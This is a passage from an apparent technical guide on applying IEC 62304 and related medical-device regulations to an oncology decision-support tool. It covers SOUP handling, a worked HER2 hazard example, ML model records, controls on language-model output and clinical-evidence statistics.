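System testing became compulsory for class A software only with the 2015 amendment to IEC 62304, so older summaries often leave it out. A 2026 correction to the German edition changes an entry in its summary table, so readers of that edition should rely on the class given after each requirement in the text.

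For class B software, the manufacturer must verify each unit but need not document its design, so it is unclear what the tester should check the unit against. Team-NB answers that the design exists in the minds of the developers and testers, and that a record of pass or fail is enough. This is a weak safeguard because a tester who shares the developer's misunderstanding will pass the faulty unit. In class C, a written design gives the tester something independent to check against.

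Notified bodies do not certify that software meets IEC 62304. According to Team-NB, they may sample the records to see whether the manufacturer really applies the standard, but the manufacturer cannot treat a successful audit as proof of full compliance. A manufacturer also cannot claim compliance if it has followed only some of the clauses for its software's safety class.

### Components the manufacturer did not write

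Most of the code in a modern application comes from third parties. IEC 62304 calls a component software of unknown provenance (SOUP) if its makers did not develop it for use in a medical device or if it lacks adequate development records. In the example tool, the operating system, the database and the open-source libraries are all SOUP.

Team-NB explains two borderline cases. A compiler, which turns source code into a program, is a development tool, but any library it adds to the finished program is SOUP. Open-source code is SOUP if the manufacturer uses it unchanged. If the manufacturer edits the code, it becomes the manufacturer's own software and must meet all the requirements for its class.

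For each SOUP component in class C software, the manufacturer must:

- record its name, maker and exact version
- specify the functions and performance that the device needs from it
- specify the hardware and software that it needs to run
- check that the architecture allows it to work properly
- review its published list of faults for any that could contribute to a hazardous situation
- plan how to deal with updates, fixes and the end of support.

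The manufacturer doesn't have to produce a detailed design for SOUP or verify its individual units, so a company might be tempted to call all its software SOUP. In 2013 Team-NB thought that nothing really prevented this, although the company would struggle to show that its product was state of the art. IEC ruled this out in 2015 with a note that a complete medical device software system cannot be SOUP.

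*Frequently Asked Questions* also contains a sample procedure that requires the supplier of any class B or C component to pass an audit, on site or by questionnaire. An audit may work for a commercial database but is unrealistic for a free library maintained by three volunteers. For such a library, the manufacturer has to rely on its own tests of the exact version it uses and repeat them before each update.

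### How a software fault leads to harm

Under ISO 14971, which IEC 62304 relies on for risk management, a hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation arises when a sequence of events exposes someone to the hazard, and this may result in harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

According to BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software*, software can contribute to hazardous situations but is not itself a hazard. Much of the work is finding the sequences of events that lead to these situations and the points where a control could interrupt them. Team-NB gives the example of software that flips an image when importing it, so that the doctor mistakes the left side of the body for the right and amputates the wrong leg.

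Clause 7 of IEC 62304 adds the steps specific to software. For classes B and C, the manufacturer identifies the items that could contribute to a hazardous situation and the possible causes, including wrong requirements, coding errors, SOUP faults and foreseeable misuse. It then defines a control for each cause, verifies that the control works and repeats the analysis when the software changes. One control can cover several causes, and Team-NB warns that a separate control for every cause may make the software more complex and therefore less safe.

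### One hazard from start to finish

F1 includes the benefit of HER2-targeted drugs only if the patient's test is positive. Suppose the laboratory has not finished the test when the tumour board meets, so the HER2 field is empty. The open-source library that reads the pathology data stores the result as yes or no, and converts the empty field to "no". F1 then shows no benefit from HER2-targeted drugs, and F3 leaves them out of its draft.

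The hazard is incorrect information about the tumour. The hazardous situation occurs when the board uses that information to plan treatment for a patient whose tumour is in fact HER2-positive. The harm is a recurrence or death that the drugs would have prevented.

To estimate the risk, the manufacturer needs a figure for each step. In this invented case, hospitals use the tool for 10,000 patients a year, and 2% of them have no HER2 result yet. The fault occurs every time the field is empty, so its probability is 1. Of the patients without a result, 15% have HER2-positive tumours. The board overlooks the missing treatment in one in ten of these cases, and one in ten of the patients who go without it dies as a result. These figures give 0.3 deaths a year, or about one every three years. The manufacturer judges this risk unacceptable, which confirms class C.

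The manufacturer next writes a new requirement, because the faulty software satisfies the existing one, "Show the benefit of HER2 drugs only for HER2-positive tumours", and would pass every test based on it. The new requirement is: "If the HER2 result is missing or equivocal, the tool shall produce no estimate or draft and shall display 'HER2 result needed'."

In the architecture, a single input checker receives the data before functions F1, F2 and F3, so one control protects all three. The detailed design allows four values for HER2 status (positive, negative, equivocal and missing), sets no default, and turns off the library's automatic conversion.

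The unit tests run the checker on each kind of input, including an empty field, a blank space and the word "pending". They must also include the number 0, because many programming languages can treat 0 as an empty value. Laboratories commonly score HER2 staining from 0 to 3+, where 0 is a negative result. An integration test then passes an incomplete pathology report through the version of the library that the manufacturer will release.

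In the system test, the tester opens a fictional patient's record that has no HER2 result and checks that the tool displays only the message. The tester then adds a positive result and checks that the tool displays the benefit of HER2-targeted drugs. Records link the hazardous situation to the software item, the cause, the control and these tests, so an auditor can trace from the hazardous situation to the tests or back.

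Some risk remains, because a clinician might type "negative" to get past the message. The manufacturer watches 15 oncologists use the tool, and none does this. As before, the true rate could still be as high as 18%, and the table uses that figure.

| Patients per year | Before the control | After the control, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| No HER2 result yet | 200 | 200 |
| Tool treats the result as negative | 200 | 36 |
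| Tumour is HER2-positive | 30 | 5.4 |
| Board overlooks the missing treatment | 3 | 0.54 |
| Patient dies as a result | 0.3 | 0.05 |

Even on this cautious estimate, the control reduces the risk by more than 80%. The remaining risk is about one death every 18 years, and the MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk balance. The manufacturer could make the tool accept a typed result only with the laboratory report number, and then retest the tool. It must weigh any remaining risk against the tool's benefits and tell users about it. No control in the software can detect an incorrect "negative" result in the laboratory report itself.

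### Keeping track of versions and problems

If a hospital reports that F1 ignored a missing HER2 result, the manufacturer first needs to know exactly which software the hospital was running. Configuration management, covered in clause 8, makes this possible. The manufacturer gives each component and document a unique version, approves changes before developers make them and keeps a history. The record for each release of the example tool would list the exact version of every library, in addition to the model file and build script already in the medical device file.

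Developers sometimes complain about how far this control extends. According to Team-NB, even refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) needs a formal change request once testing and integration have begun. The manufacturer can decide how much each request covers, so a team could approve a week's tidying of the input checker under one request.

Clause 9 sets out how to resolve a problem. The manufacturer writes a report, investigates the cause and its effect on safety, and informs the people who need to know. If the software needs a change, the manufacturer makes it through the clause 8 process, then verifies that it has fixed the problem without creating another. The manufacturer also looks for trends. After the HER2 report, for example, it should check whether the library also converts missing hormone-receptor results to "no".

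The same process applies to faults that testers find before release. The manufacturer may reject a report as a misunderstanding, but it must record the decision. For released software, it must also consider whether it has to notify the authorities.

### The FDA's documentation levels

The FDA has its own scheme for how much software documentation a submission needs. In 2023 it replaced three "levels of concern" with two documentation levels, basic and enhanced. The enhanced level applies if a failure of any software function could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. The manufacturer assesses this before considering any risk controls.

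At the basic level, the submission includes the requirements, the architecture, the risk management file, the system tests and a summary of other testing. The enhanced level adds the detailed design and the full unit and integration tests.

The Johner Institute cautions that the FDA's documentation levels do not correspond directly to the IEC 62304 safety classes. The FDA's levels determine what a manufacturer submits, while IEC 62304 determines what it must create. Outside controls also affect the two differently, so if a manufacturer proved that clinicians reliably caught F1's errors, F1 could fall to class A under IEC 62304 and still need enhanced documentation in an American submission. The example tool as a whole needs enhanced documentation, and class C records would supply most of it.

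### Agile development

IEC states that IEC 62304 does not prescribe a particular life-cycle model, although the order of its clauses suggests completing all the requirements before the design and all the design before the code. In agile development, a team builds software in short cycles and adjusts its plans as it learns. Team-NB concludes that agile teams can comply if they complete the standard's activities, even in small steps, and keep the documents consistent and under version control.

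An agile team could handle the missing HER2 result in a two-week cycle. It would not count the work as finished until it had updated the requirement, risk file, design and tests along with the code. Before release, the team would still have to run the system tests on the complete product, because a later cycle might have broken something.

The argument that agile methods are compatible with IEC 62304 is based on the standard's wording, not on comparisons of results between agile and other teams. The Johner Institute describes agile methods as a reality in most software departments, which suggests that manufacturers can make the combination work, but we can't tell from this which approach lets fewer dangerous faults reach patients.

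### Criticisms of the standard

The Johner Institute objects that classes B and C apply only to software with an unacceptable risk, which a manufacturer generally may not sell. Read literally, the standard would allow only class A software on the market. The sensible reading is that the manufacturer assigns the class before counting the controls inside the software. For example, F1 poses an unacceptable risk without its input checker, and the class determines how carefully the manufacturer must build that checker. The standard should explain this more clearly.

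The clause on requirements also causes trouble because it mixes what the software must do with how developers will build it, for example by listing databases among the requirements. The Johner Institute has seen even large companies write two sets of requirements, one for auditors and one for developers. IEC 62304 does not require this, because manufacturers can choose the format of their documents. A company that keeps a second set for auditors has misunderstood the standard, and the developers' set is the one that affects patients.

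Others consider the standard too lenient. The Johner Institute wrote in 2025 that it "defines the lower limit of non-professionalism" and should not be considered the state of the art, but in 2026 the institute described the amended version as the state of the art. The two statements are compatible if the first is about good engineering and the second is about what assessors currently expect. In either case, the manufacturer of the example tool should treat the class C requirements as a minimum.

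The rules for older software have attracted criticism too. Since 2015, clause 4.4 has allowed a manufacturer to keep using software that was legally on the market but lacks the records the standard now requires. The manufacturer reviews past incidents, analyses the risks, compares its records with the main requirements and decides which gaps to fill. It must at least have records of system tests. This is reasonable for a calculator with ten years of safe use. But in Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Christian Kaestner, one of the 73 experts revising the standard, says that some companies have used the clause to cheat. The example tool is new, so its manufacturer cannot use this clause.

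### The second edition

The committee has been trying to replace the 2006 text for years. IEC's *Health software* (2019), a draft from an earlier attempt, kept the safety classes but extended the standard beyond medical devices. That attempt stalled because the main parties could not agree, but it produced a short design specification that guides the current work.

The new edition of IEC 62304 is still a draft. The committee received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft, and the Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that a second committee draft would come next. The IEC forecasts publication in October 2028, but the institute does not expect the final draft before 2028, so publication may slip to 2029.

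Some companies have announced much earlier dates. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* gave 12 August 2026 as the publication date and said that the final-draft stage had begun in May. A later version of the page moved publication to late 2026 or after. The project record in *IEC 62304 ED2*, from the Serbian standards body ISS, shows only the committee-draft stage. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), updated in October, gives August as the expected date of the next committee draft. Critical Software may have mistaken that draft for the finished standard.

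The draft second edition would replace the three safety classes with two "software process rigour levels". NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) equates Level I with class A and Level II with classes B and C combined, but the proposed criteria for Level I are stricter than those for class A. IntuitionLabs reports that software would qualify for Level I only if an early risk analysis found that it could not contribute to a hazardous situation. Software that implements a risk control would be Level II. If the committee keeps these criteria, manufacturers could no longer rely on a clinician's review to reach the lowest level.

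The change would end arguments about whether an injury is serious, but makers of class B software might have to do more work. An app that guides arm exercises after breast surgery could face the same rules as software that influences chemotherapy. According to the Johner Institute, members of the German committee are discussing whether manufacturers could avoid this by using their development plans to vary how much work they do within Level II. That would partly bring back classes B and C. Kaestner also questions whether two levels will be simpler. He expects the new edition to require some architecture planning at both levels.

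The standard's scope would grow from medical device software to all health software. IEC's draft scope includes hospital information systems, electronic health records and software that contains AI, but excludes data quality and the validation of what an AI system has learned. The standard would no longer require ISO 14971, because many of these products are not medical devices. Device manufacturers would still have to manage risks under the MDR, and ISO 14971 would remain the obvious way to do it.

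For now, the manufacturer of the example tool should follow the 2006 text with its 2015 amendment, since a draft cannot support a claim of conformity. If the manufacturer keeps full class C records, it should have little to add for Level II.

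## Applying the standards to machine-learned and language models

IEC 62304 currently contains no guidance on AI. Its tasks suit software like F1, where a person specifies in advance what the program should do and a tester checks each part against that specification. If F1 overestimates the benefit of chemotherapy, a developer can compare the code with the published paper and find the wrong coefficient.

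A training program derived F2's prediction rule from past patients, so nobody decided in advance what it should predict for a 58-year-old with a 23 mm tumour, for example. The standard is even harder to apply to F3, because another company trained its language model for general use on data that the manufacturer cannot inspect. The manufacturer can apply the standard to both functions, but has to work out for itself what several of the required records should contain.

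### Where a trained model doesn't fit

Suppose F2 consists of 400 small decision trees, each of which raises or lowers the predicted risk a little. One tree splits patients at a tumour size of 23 mm because that split reduced the error on past patients during training. A tester can verify that the tree returns its stored value, but no requirement specifies whether the split should be at 23 mm or 21 mm. Passing 400 such tests would not show that F2 predicts risk well.

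Class C also requires a detailed design of each unit. The Johner Institute objects to this even for ordinary software, because a unit is by definition a part that the manufacturer does not divide further, which leaves little to design. For F2, the practical answer is to treat the whole model as one unit. Its design describes the inputs and their encoding, the type of model, the form of the output and the training procedure. The team then verifies the unit by testing it on data from patients who were not in the training set.

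Problem reports about predicted risks are also harder to assess. If F2 predicts a 14% risk of recurrence and the patient's cancer returns, the prediction may still have been right, since cancer should return in about one in seven such patients. The manufacturer checks the inputs and the version as usual, but it needs the outcomes of many patients to show that 14% was wrong.

Everything around the model is ordinary software, and IEC 62304 applies to it unchanged. Mistakes in this software can be as dangerous as mistakes in the model. If the software passes tumour sizes in centimetres to a model trained on millimetres, the model will treat every tumour as a tenth of its real size. The team catches this with an integration test that runs data from 500 patients through the finished product and checks that its predictions match those from the data scientists' own copy of the model.

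Regulators are taking the same approach. IMDRF's April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, builds on ISO 13485 and IEC 62304 and adds material specific to AI. Under the draft, manufacturers should also consider whether they need AI at all. F2's developers should therefore fit an ordinary formula to the same data. If the formula predicts nearly as well, it is the better product because clinicians can check it.

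### A working mapping for F2

The table gives each element of IEC 62304 an equivalent in F2's development. The figures are invented.

| Element of IEC 62304 | Equivalent for F2 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration item | Training data | Version 3 of the data set, 5,000 patients from four hospitals |
| Configuration item | Labels | Whether and when each cancer returned, who decided this and under which instructions |
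| Configuration item | Code | The scripts for cleaning the data and training the model |
| Configuration item | Weights, the numbers the model learned | The model file, with a code that changes if anyone alters the file |
| Configuration item | Thresholds | Low risk below 15%, high risk from 25% |
| Software requirement | Performance target | "F2 shall put two patients in the right order of risk at least 72% of the time" |
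| Verification | Locked test set | 1,200 of the 5,000 patients, whom the developers never use for training |
| Risk control | Limits based on calibration and subgroup results | No F2 result for groups in which it has not proved reliable |

The two thresholds are easy to overlook, but moving the lower one from 15% to 18% would relabel many patients as low-risk without changing the model, so it needs the same approval as a code change.

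The team can accidentally spoil the test set by using it to choose between versions of F2. Suppose it trains 20 versions that all rank patients correctly 70% of the time, and chance typically moves each test score up or down by 1.5 percentage points. If the team tries all 20 on the test set, and the chance errors are independent, the best score will average nearly 73%. That is enough to pass the 72% target, even though the version with that score is no better than the others. Versions tested on the same patients tend to share their errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

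The developers should therefore compare versions on a separate tuning set of, say, 600 patients, and train on the remaining 3,200. Someone outside the development team keeps the test set, runs only the chosen version on it and logs every use. ISO's final draft of a risk-management specification (2026) also requires that training and test data do not overlap. Preventing overlap takes some care because a woman treated at two of the four hospitals may appear twice under different patient numbers.

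Machine-learning engineers often call the data they use to tune a model a "validation set", but in device regulation "validation" means showing that the product meets the needs of its intended use. IMDRF recommends avoiding the word for tuning. Otherwise, an auditor who reads "validated on 600 patients" in F2's file may mistake a routine development step for proof that the product works.

### Calibration and subgroups

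A model can rank patients well and still give all of them a risk that is too low. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If F2 is well calibrated, the cancer should return in about 14% of the patients whose predicted risk of recurrence is about 14%. Calibration is vital for F2 because its labels depend on the percentage itself, and a clinician who sees "low risk" may advise against chemotherapy.

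Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration in a subgroup. Suppose the test set includes 60 patients aged over 80. F2 predicts an average risk of 9% for them, and the cancer returns in nine of them, or 15%. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 26%, so F2's prediction may be accurate for this group or may be only about a third of the true risk.

Such a result does not control any risk until the manufacturer acts on it. The manufacturer could collect data on more patients over 80, limit the intended purpose to younger patients, or have the input checker withhold F2's result for patients over 80. It could also put a warning in the instructions, but ISO 14971 ranks warnings below design changes, and busy clinicians may not read them.

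The manufacturer also has to decide how many patients are enough and how large an error is acceptable. ISO's specification lists sample size and label reliability as concerns but rarely explains how to measure them or what level to accept, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026).

The people who make these decisions need to understand the data as well as the software. In its draft, ISO asks for a team whose expertise includes machine learning, IT, software validation, usability and the clinical workflow. In F2's data, a blank recurrence field might mean that the cancer never came back or that the patient moved away. A data scientist working alone could easily treat both as good outcomes.

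### Records that let someone rebuild the model

Kaestner, one of the experts revising IEC 62304, summarises the draft's approach to configuration control simply: a manufacturer must control whatever it needs to recreate the software. For ordinary software, that is mainly the source code, the libraries and the build tools. A third party who wanted to rebuild F2 would also need:

- the patient data as the hospitals supplied them, and the rules for including and excluding patients
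- the scripts that cleaned and converted the data
- the labels, with the instructions the annotators followed
- the list of patients in the training, tuning and test sets
- the training code, its settings and the random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices
- the exact library versions and the type of processor
- the final model file, the thresholds and the test report, to compare with the rebuilt model.

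Useful templates for the data records already exist. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025), which concerns cameras that inspect medical devices in factories, proposes a specification sheet for each data set. The sheet covers versions, storage location, the number of examples per class, the labelling process and known sources of bias. For F2, the classes would be patients with and without a recurrence. IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026) covers data management for AI in clinical devices. Data suppliers can also use it, so the manufacturer could require it in its contract with the annotation firm.

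These records are also useful after release. Suppose one hospital turns out to have recorded new cancers in the other breast as distant recurrences. If the manufacturer knows where each record came from and what happened to it, it can find the affected patients and work out how much the error distorted F2.

The best test of the records is to have an engineer who did not build F2 use them to make a working copy. The copy may not match F2 exactly, since processors working in parallel can round numbers differently from run to run. The manufacturer should set a tolerance beforehand, for example that no patient's prediction may differ by more than half a percentage point.

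If privacy law requires a hospital to delete some patients' records, nobody can rebuild exactly the same model that was trained on them. The manufacturer should agree on retention periods with the hospitals before training starts, and keep the model file and test results even if the data must be deleted.

### A purchased language model as SOUP

A purchased language model is SOUP, because its supplier did not develop it for use in a medical device. IMDRF's draft recommends following good practice for SOUP when a device includes such a model. The instructions F3 sends to the model, the code that selects guideline passages and the checks on the finished draft are the manufacturer's own class C software, not SOUP.

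| Task for SOUP | What the manufacturer can do for F3 | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the exact version | Request a dated model version and record the settings | Whether the supplier has altered a model that runs on its own servers |
| Specify functions and performance | Require a fixed format and a guideline passage for every proposed treatment | How the model will behave with an unusual patient |
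| Specify what it needs to run | Record the supplier's interface and the maximum length of text | Whether answers get worse as the letters approach that length, except by testing |
| Review known faults | Read release notes and published evaluations | Which faults matter in oncology, since suppliers seldom publish a fault list like a database maker's |
| Plan for updates and withdrawal | Keep test cases that any replacement must pass | When the supplier will retire the version |

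Pinning a version means configuring F3 to call one dated release of the model and never "the latest". Pinning prevents an announced upgrade from reaching hospitals before the manufacturer has tested it. If the manufacturer downloads an open-weight model, it can also verify that the file has not changed.

General-purpose models are rarely trained on data that represent a device's patients, so IMDRF suggests fine-tuning, which means training a bought-in model further on more relevant data. But Team-NB reads IEC 62304 to mean that open-source code becomes a manufacturer's own software once the manufacturer edits it. The same logic could apply to a model whose weights the manufacturer changes, yet the manufacturer could not write a conventional design for billions of weights. A sensible compromise is to treat the original model as SOUP, keep the same records for the fine-tuning as for F2, and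 test the result as the manufacturer's own software.

### Limits on F3's output

Language models sometimes invent references. The manufacturer can largely prevent this by giving the model numbered guideline passages and letting it return only the numbers. Ordinary code then inserts the text of each passage and rejects any number not on the list. The model could still cite a real passage that doesn't support the proposed treatment, so F3 should show the passage beside the proposal.

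An omitted contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment) is harder to prevent. Some HER2-targeted drugs and some chemotherapy can damage the heart. If the patient's heart failure is recorded as a coded diagnosis, ordinary code can check every proposed drug against it. If it appears only in the third clinic letter, F3 depends on the language model to extract it, and if the model fails to, a check of the draft's format won't reveal the omission.

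The same case can also produce different drafts. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) notes that generative systems, unlike conventional software, can respond differently to similar inputs. F3 might propose chemotherapy on one run and hormone treatment alone on the next. Turning down the model's randomness setting reduces this variation but may not eliminate it on a supplier's shared servers.

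F3 could store the first draft and show it to everyone until the patient's data change. The tumour board would then not see two conflicting proposals, but the stored draft might be the worse one. A stronger control is to generate five drafts and withhold the proposal if they recommend different treatments. This takes five times as much computing and does not catch an error that the model makes every time.

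### Testing F3 with repeated runs

The manufacturer should run each test case several times, because a single run can miss an intermittent error. If the model omits a patient's heart failure from 20% of its drafts, one run would miss the error four times out of five, while five runs would reveal it about two times out of three. The case should count as failed if any draft omits the contraindication.

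It also needs many different cases, because repeated runs on one patient show how the model's output varies but give little evidence about other patients. If F3 passes all of 40 cases with a contraindication buried in the letters, the true failure rate among such cases could still be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, F3 would have to pass about 300 such cases without a failure. Five runs of each would produce 1,500 drafts, and an oncologist who spent four minutes on each would need 100 hours to review them. The manufacturer would have to repeat much of this work for every new model version.

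Automated checks can reduce the effort. The manufacturer knows which condition it placed in each test letter, so a program can search the draft for that condition, but it can't check whether the draft's conclusion is right. A second language model could assess the conclusion, but the manufacturer would first have to compare its assessments with those of oncologists, especially on drafts with dangerous errors. Both models may also miss the same errors.

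Even a perfect score would apply only to cases like those in the test, so F3 needs the oncologist's review as well as these controls. The manufacturer should make that review easier by listing which letters F3 used and which contraindications it found. An empty list would at least prompt the oncologist to ask whether F3 had missed something.

### Guidance for AI devices

Several documents cover what IEC 62304 leaves out. None is harmonised under the MDR, but manufacturers can use them to argue that their methods are state of the art.

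The ten principles of good machine learning practice that the IMDRF issued in 2025 are the broadest guidance. They include using representative data, independent test sets and expertise from several disciplines. They are sound but too general for a team to use in deciding when F2 is good enough. The IMDRF's draft framework adds the practical detail.

Notified bodies use a common questionnaire on AI, which the German bodies drew up and Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, later adopted. It shows what assessors are likely to ask about data, training, testing and release, though it is not law. The manufacturer should answer it before the assessment, while there is still time to fill any gaps.

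In the United States, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* describes what a submission for an AI device should contain. It includes an example of a model card, which is a short summary of a model's purpose, data and performance. The FDA issued the document as a draft in January 2025 and has not yet finalised it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising this guidance and issuing a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

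In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, a specification on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. NSF considers the most useful part to be a table of hazards, the events that lead to harm, and possible controls. The specification excludes devices that use language models or generative AI, which NSF considers contradictory because such models meet its own definition of machine learning. Read literally, the exclusion covers the whole example tool, including F2, because F3 is part of the same device. The manufacturer should still apply the specification to F2 and explain in the risk file how it dealt with F3.

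A testing standard, IEC 63450, is in development. According to BSI's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices*, IEC 62304 already sets the requirements for testing medical software, and the new standard adds tests for the AI component. DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes its main scope as locked models and models that learn under the manufacturer's control. F2 is a locked model. More specialised standards cover types of product that are already common. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence enabled Medical Devices* (2025), for example, is a draft on testing software that analyses lung images, so it is of little use for a recurrence predictor.

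The second edition of IEC 62304 will probably add little on AI. Its 2025 draft contained requirements for planning AI development, but IntuitionLabs reports that by July 2026 the committee had moved the material to an annex with no mandatory requirements. Kaestner's webinar describes the small role of AI in the standard as a deliberate choice. The choice is reasonable because methods for building AI change much faster than a standard that takes years to revise, but manufacturers and assessors still lack an agreed minimum.

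| Document | Main use for the example tool | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good machine learning practice principles | Planning F2 | Final |
| IMDRF life-cycle framework | Records for F2, supplier checks for F3 | Draft |
| Notified bodies' questionnaire | Preparing for the EU assessment | In use, not binding |
| FDA guidance on AI life cycles | Preparing an American submission | Draft |
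| ISO/TS 24971-2 | F2's risk file | Published |
| IEC PAS 63621 | Managing F2's data | Published |
| IEC 63450 | Testing F2 | Draft for vote |
| AI annex of IEC 62304 | Planning F2 and F3 | Working draft, guidance only |

F3 has the least support. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way, so F3's manufacturer has no approved product to compare it with. The FDA's discussion paper on such devices is not guidance. It contains 26 questions, some about "device master files" for language models (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*).

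A model's supplier could use such a file to give the FDA information about the model, which a device manufacturer could then refer to in its own submission. This might ease the problem that suppliers won't show a ten-person company how they trained their models. However, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its device was safe and effective.

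### What building under these rules takes

Detailed accounts by development teams are rare. In *The AMPEL Platform*, Steinbach, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) describe a decision-support system that Leipzig's university hospital built for its own use under the MDR's exemption for hospitals and put into service in early 2026. They knew of no public example of such a system that included its source code or completed technical documentation.

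The hospital had software from a research project that ran from 2019 to 2022. The team drew on that experience but wrote the new platform from scratch, which let them follow the regulatory requirements from the beginning. The team extended the hospital's existing ISO 9001 quality system with the help of a university institute and did not seek ISO 13485 certification. Turning the research project into a platform took four years and required a new hospital department and a paid legal opinion.

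The Leipzig team's effort is not a reliable forecast for a company's own product. Part of that effort went into finding a lawful way to share the team's code with other hospitals, but under the exemption it did not need a notified body's assessment.

The most useful lesson for F2 is the decision to start again. A data scientist can build a promising prototype in a few weeks without recording which patients were in which data set. Reconstructing those records later may be impossible, so it is often cheaper to keep the idea, discard the prototype and retrain the model in a controlled process.

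Steinbach and colleagues have since published the platform's code and its quality documents as templates. Another hospital can include the code as software of unknown provenance (SOUP), which requires less documentation but leaves little freedom to adapt it, or copy parts into its own software, which it must then document and test itself. Either way, it has to write the module that reads patient data, which the Leipzig team left out so that the published code would not count as a medical device.

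## Gathering the clinical evidence

The tests described so far can show that the example tool produces the output its developers intended. The clinical evaluation addresses whether that output helps a tumour board. For this evaluation, the manufacturer plans, collects and appraises clinical data on the device's safety, performance and benefit. The MDR sets no fixed amount of evidence, so the manufacturer decides how much its device needs and justifies the choice, which the notified body accepts or disputes.

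MDCG's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) divides the evidence into three parts. A valid clinical association means the software's output is linked to the patient's condition, as tumour size is linked to survival. Technical performance means the software turns its inputs into the intended output accurately and reliably. Clinical performance means the output is clinically relevant when the intended users use the software for the intended patients.

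| Part | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | Published research linking its inputs to survival | Published research on each input, and new data on the combination | Guidelines supporting the treatments it proposes |
| Technical performance | The same answers as the published formula | Correct data handling and stable predictions | Repeated runs, real guideline passages, no missed contraindications |
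| Clinical performance | Published validations in similar patients, and a usability test | Accuracy in patients from hospitals that supplied no training data | A study of clinicians working with its drafts |

Under the guidance, the benefit of software may be accurate medical information, since the patient's outcome also depends on later treatment. F2's manufacturer therefore doesn't have to prove that patients live longer unless it claims that they do. This is a lenient standard, because doctors can ignore accurate information or misread it.

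### When existing data are enough

Literature and professional guidelines are often enough to show a valid clinical association. They are not enough for one of the MDCG's examples, an app that measures sleep quality and predicts whether a breathing machine will help a patient with sleep apnoea. The literature firmly links sleep quality to health, but not to the success of the treatment, so the manufacturer has to fill that gap with its own data. F2 has a similar gap. Node count and grade are well-established predictors of recurrence, but nobody has published evidence on the way F2 combines them.

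Literature is harder to use for clinical performance. Under the MDR, clinical data must come from the device itself or from an equivalent one. Equivalence lets a manufacturer use another device's data in its clinical evaluation but never replaces the evaluation (MDCG guidance, 2020). F1 is a good candidate for equivalence. If it uses the same formula, inputs and patient group as an existing calculator, the manufacturer can run thousands of cases through both and show that the results match. F2 is a poor candidate because a competitor's model was trained on data from other patients and may give a different result for the same woman. F3 has no obvious equivalent.

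The MDR also lets a manufacturer rely on non-clinical tests alone if it can justify why clinical data are not appropriate. That route would be hard to defend for software that influences chemotherapy.

A clinical investigation is a systematic study in people to assess a device's safety or performance. According to the MDCG, software that predicts a patient's future or affects treatment decisions "may" need a prospective study, which follows patients forward from the start. All three functions of the example tool fit that description. But "may" is open to interpretation, and the MDCG proposes only a retrospective study, on data already collected, for the sleep app's prediction. The manufacturer of F2 can reasonably cite that example if it has enough good data from the right patients.

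Under the MDR, the clinical evaluation of a class III device must include a clinical investigation unless an exception applies. For a class IIb device, the manufacturer can argue that other data suffice. The sales slide about skipping chemotherapy could therefore move the software into a higher class and oblige the company to run a clinical investigation. Under the IVDR, the manufacturer must carry out clinical performance studies for every class unless it justifies relying on other data.

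### F2's accuracy in numbers

Suppose the manufacturer tests F2 on 1,000 patients, 150 of whom had a recurrence within ten years, and counts an intermediate or high label as a flag. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a recurrence whom F2 flags, here 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without a recurrence whom F2 does not flag, here 80%.

| | Cancer returned | Cancer did not return | Total |
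|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 135 | 170 | 305 |
| No alarm | 15 | 680 | 695 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Only 135 of the 305 alarms (44%) are correct, because patients without a recurrence outnumber those with one by almost six to one. Missing 15 patients is the greater danger, since they may go without chemotherapy because they were labelled low-risk. They make up about 2% of the 695 patients with that label, and an oncologist considering leaving out chemotherapy needs this percentage more than the sensitivity.

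The manufacturer also has to show how certain the 90% sensitivity figure is. Only patients with a recurrence count towards sensitivity, so estimating it to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or about 139 recurrences. If 15% of patients have a recurrence, the study needs about 930 patients. F2's locked test set of 1,200 is large enough overall, but it contains only nine recurrences among patients over 80. If F2 caught eight of those nine, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in that group would run from 52% to almost 100%.

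The example also assumes better performance than F2's target requires, which is to put two patients in the right order of risk 72% of the time. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a model that only just meets this target would raise about 575 false alarms to catch the same 135 recurrences, and only 19% of its alarms would be correct. A manufacturer that advertises a high sensitivity should therefore always give the specificity at the same threshold.

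### How well a published formula travels

The evidence for PREDICT Breast, the free British calculator, is a good model for a tool like F1. *External validation of PREDICT Breast v3.1 for overall survival in international cohorts* (Verheul, Doornkamp and colleagues, 2026) compared the calculator's predictions with the actual survival of 221,636 Dutch and 84,928 Swedish patients. PREDICT put patients in the right order of risk about 75% of the time in both countries. On average, its predictions of ten-year mortality were nearly perfect in Sweden and slightly too low in the Netherlands. PREDICT's developer supplied the algorithm and co-wrote the paper, so the study was not fully independent, but the data came from national registries.

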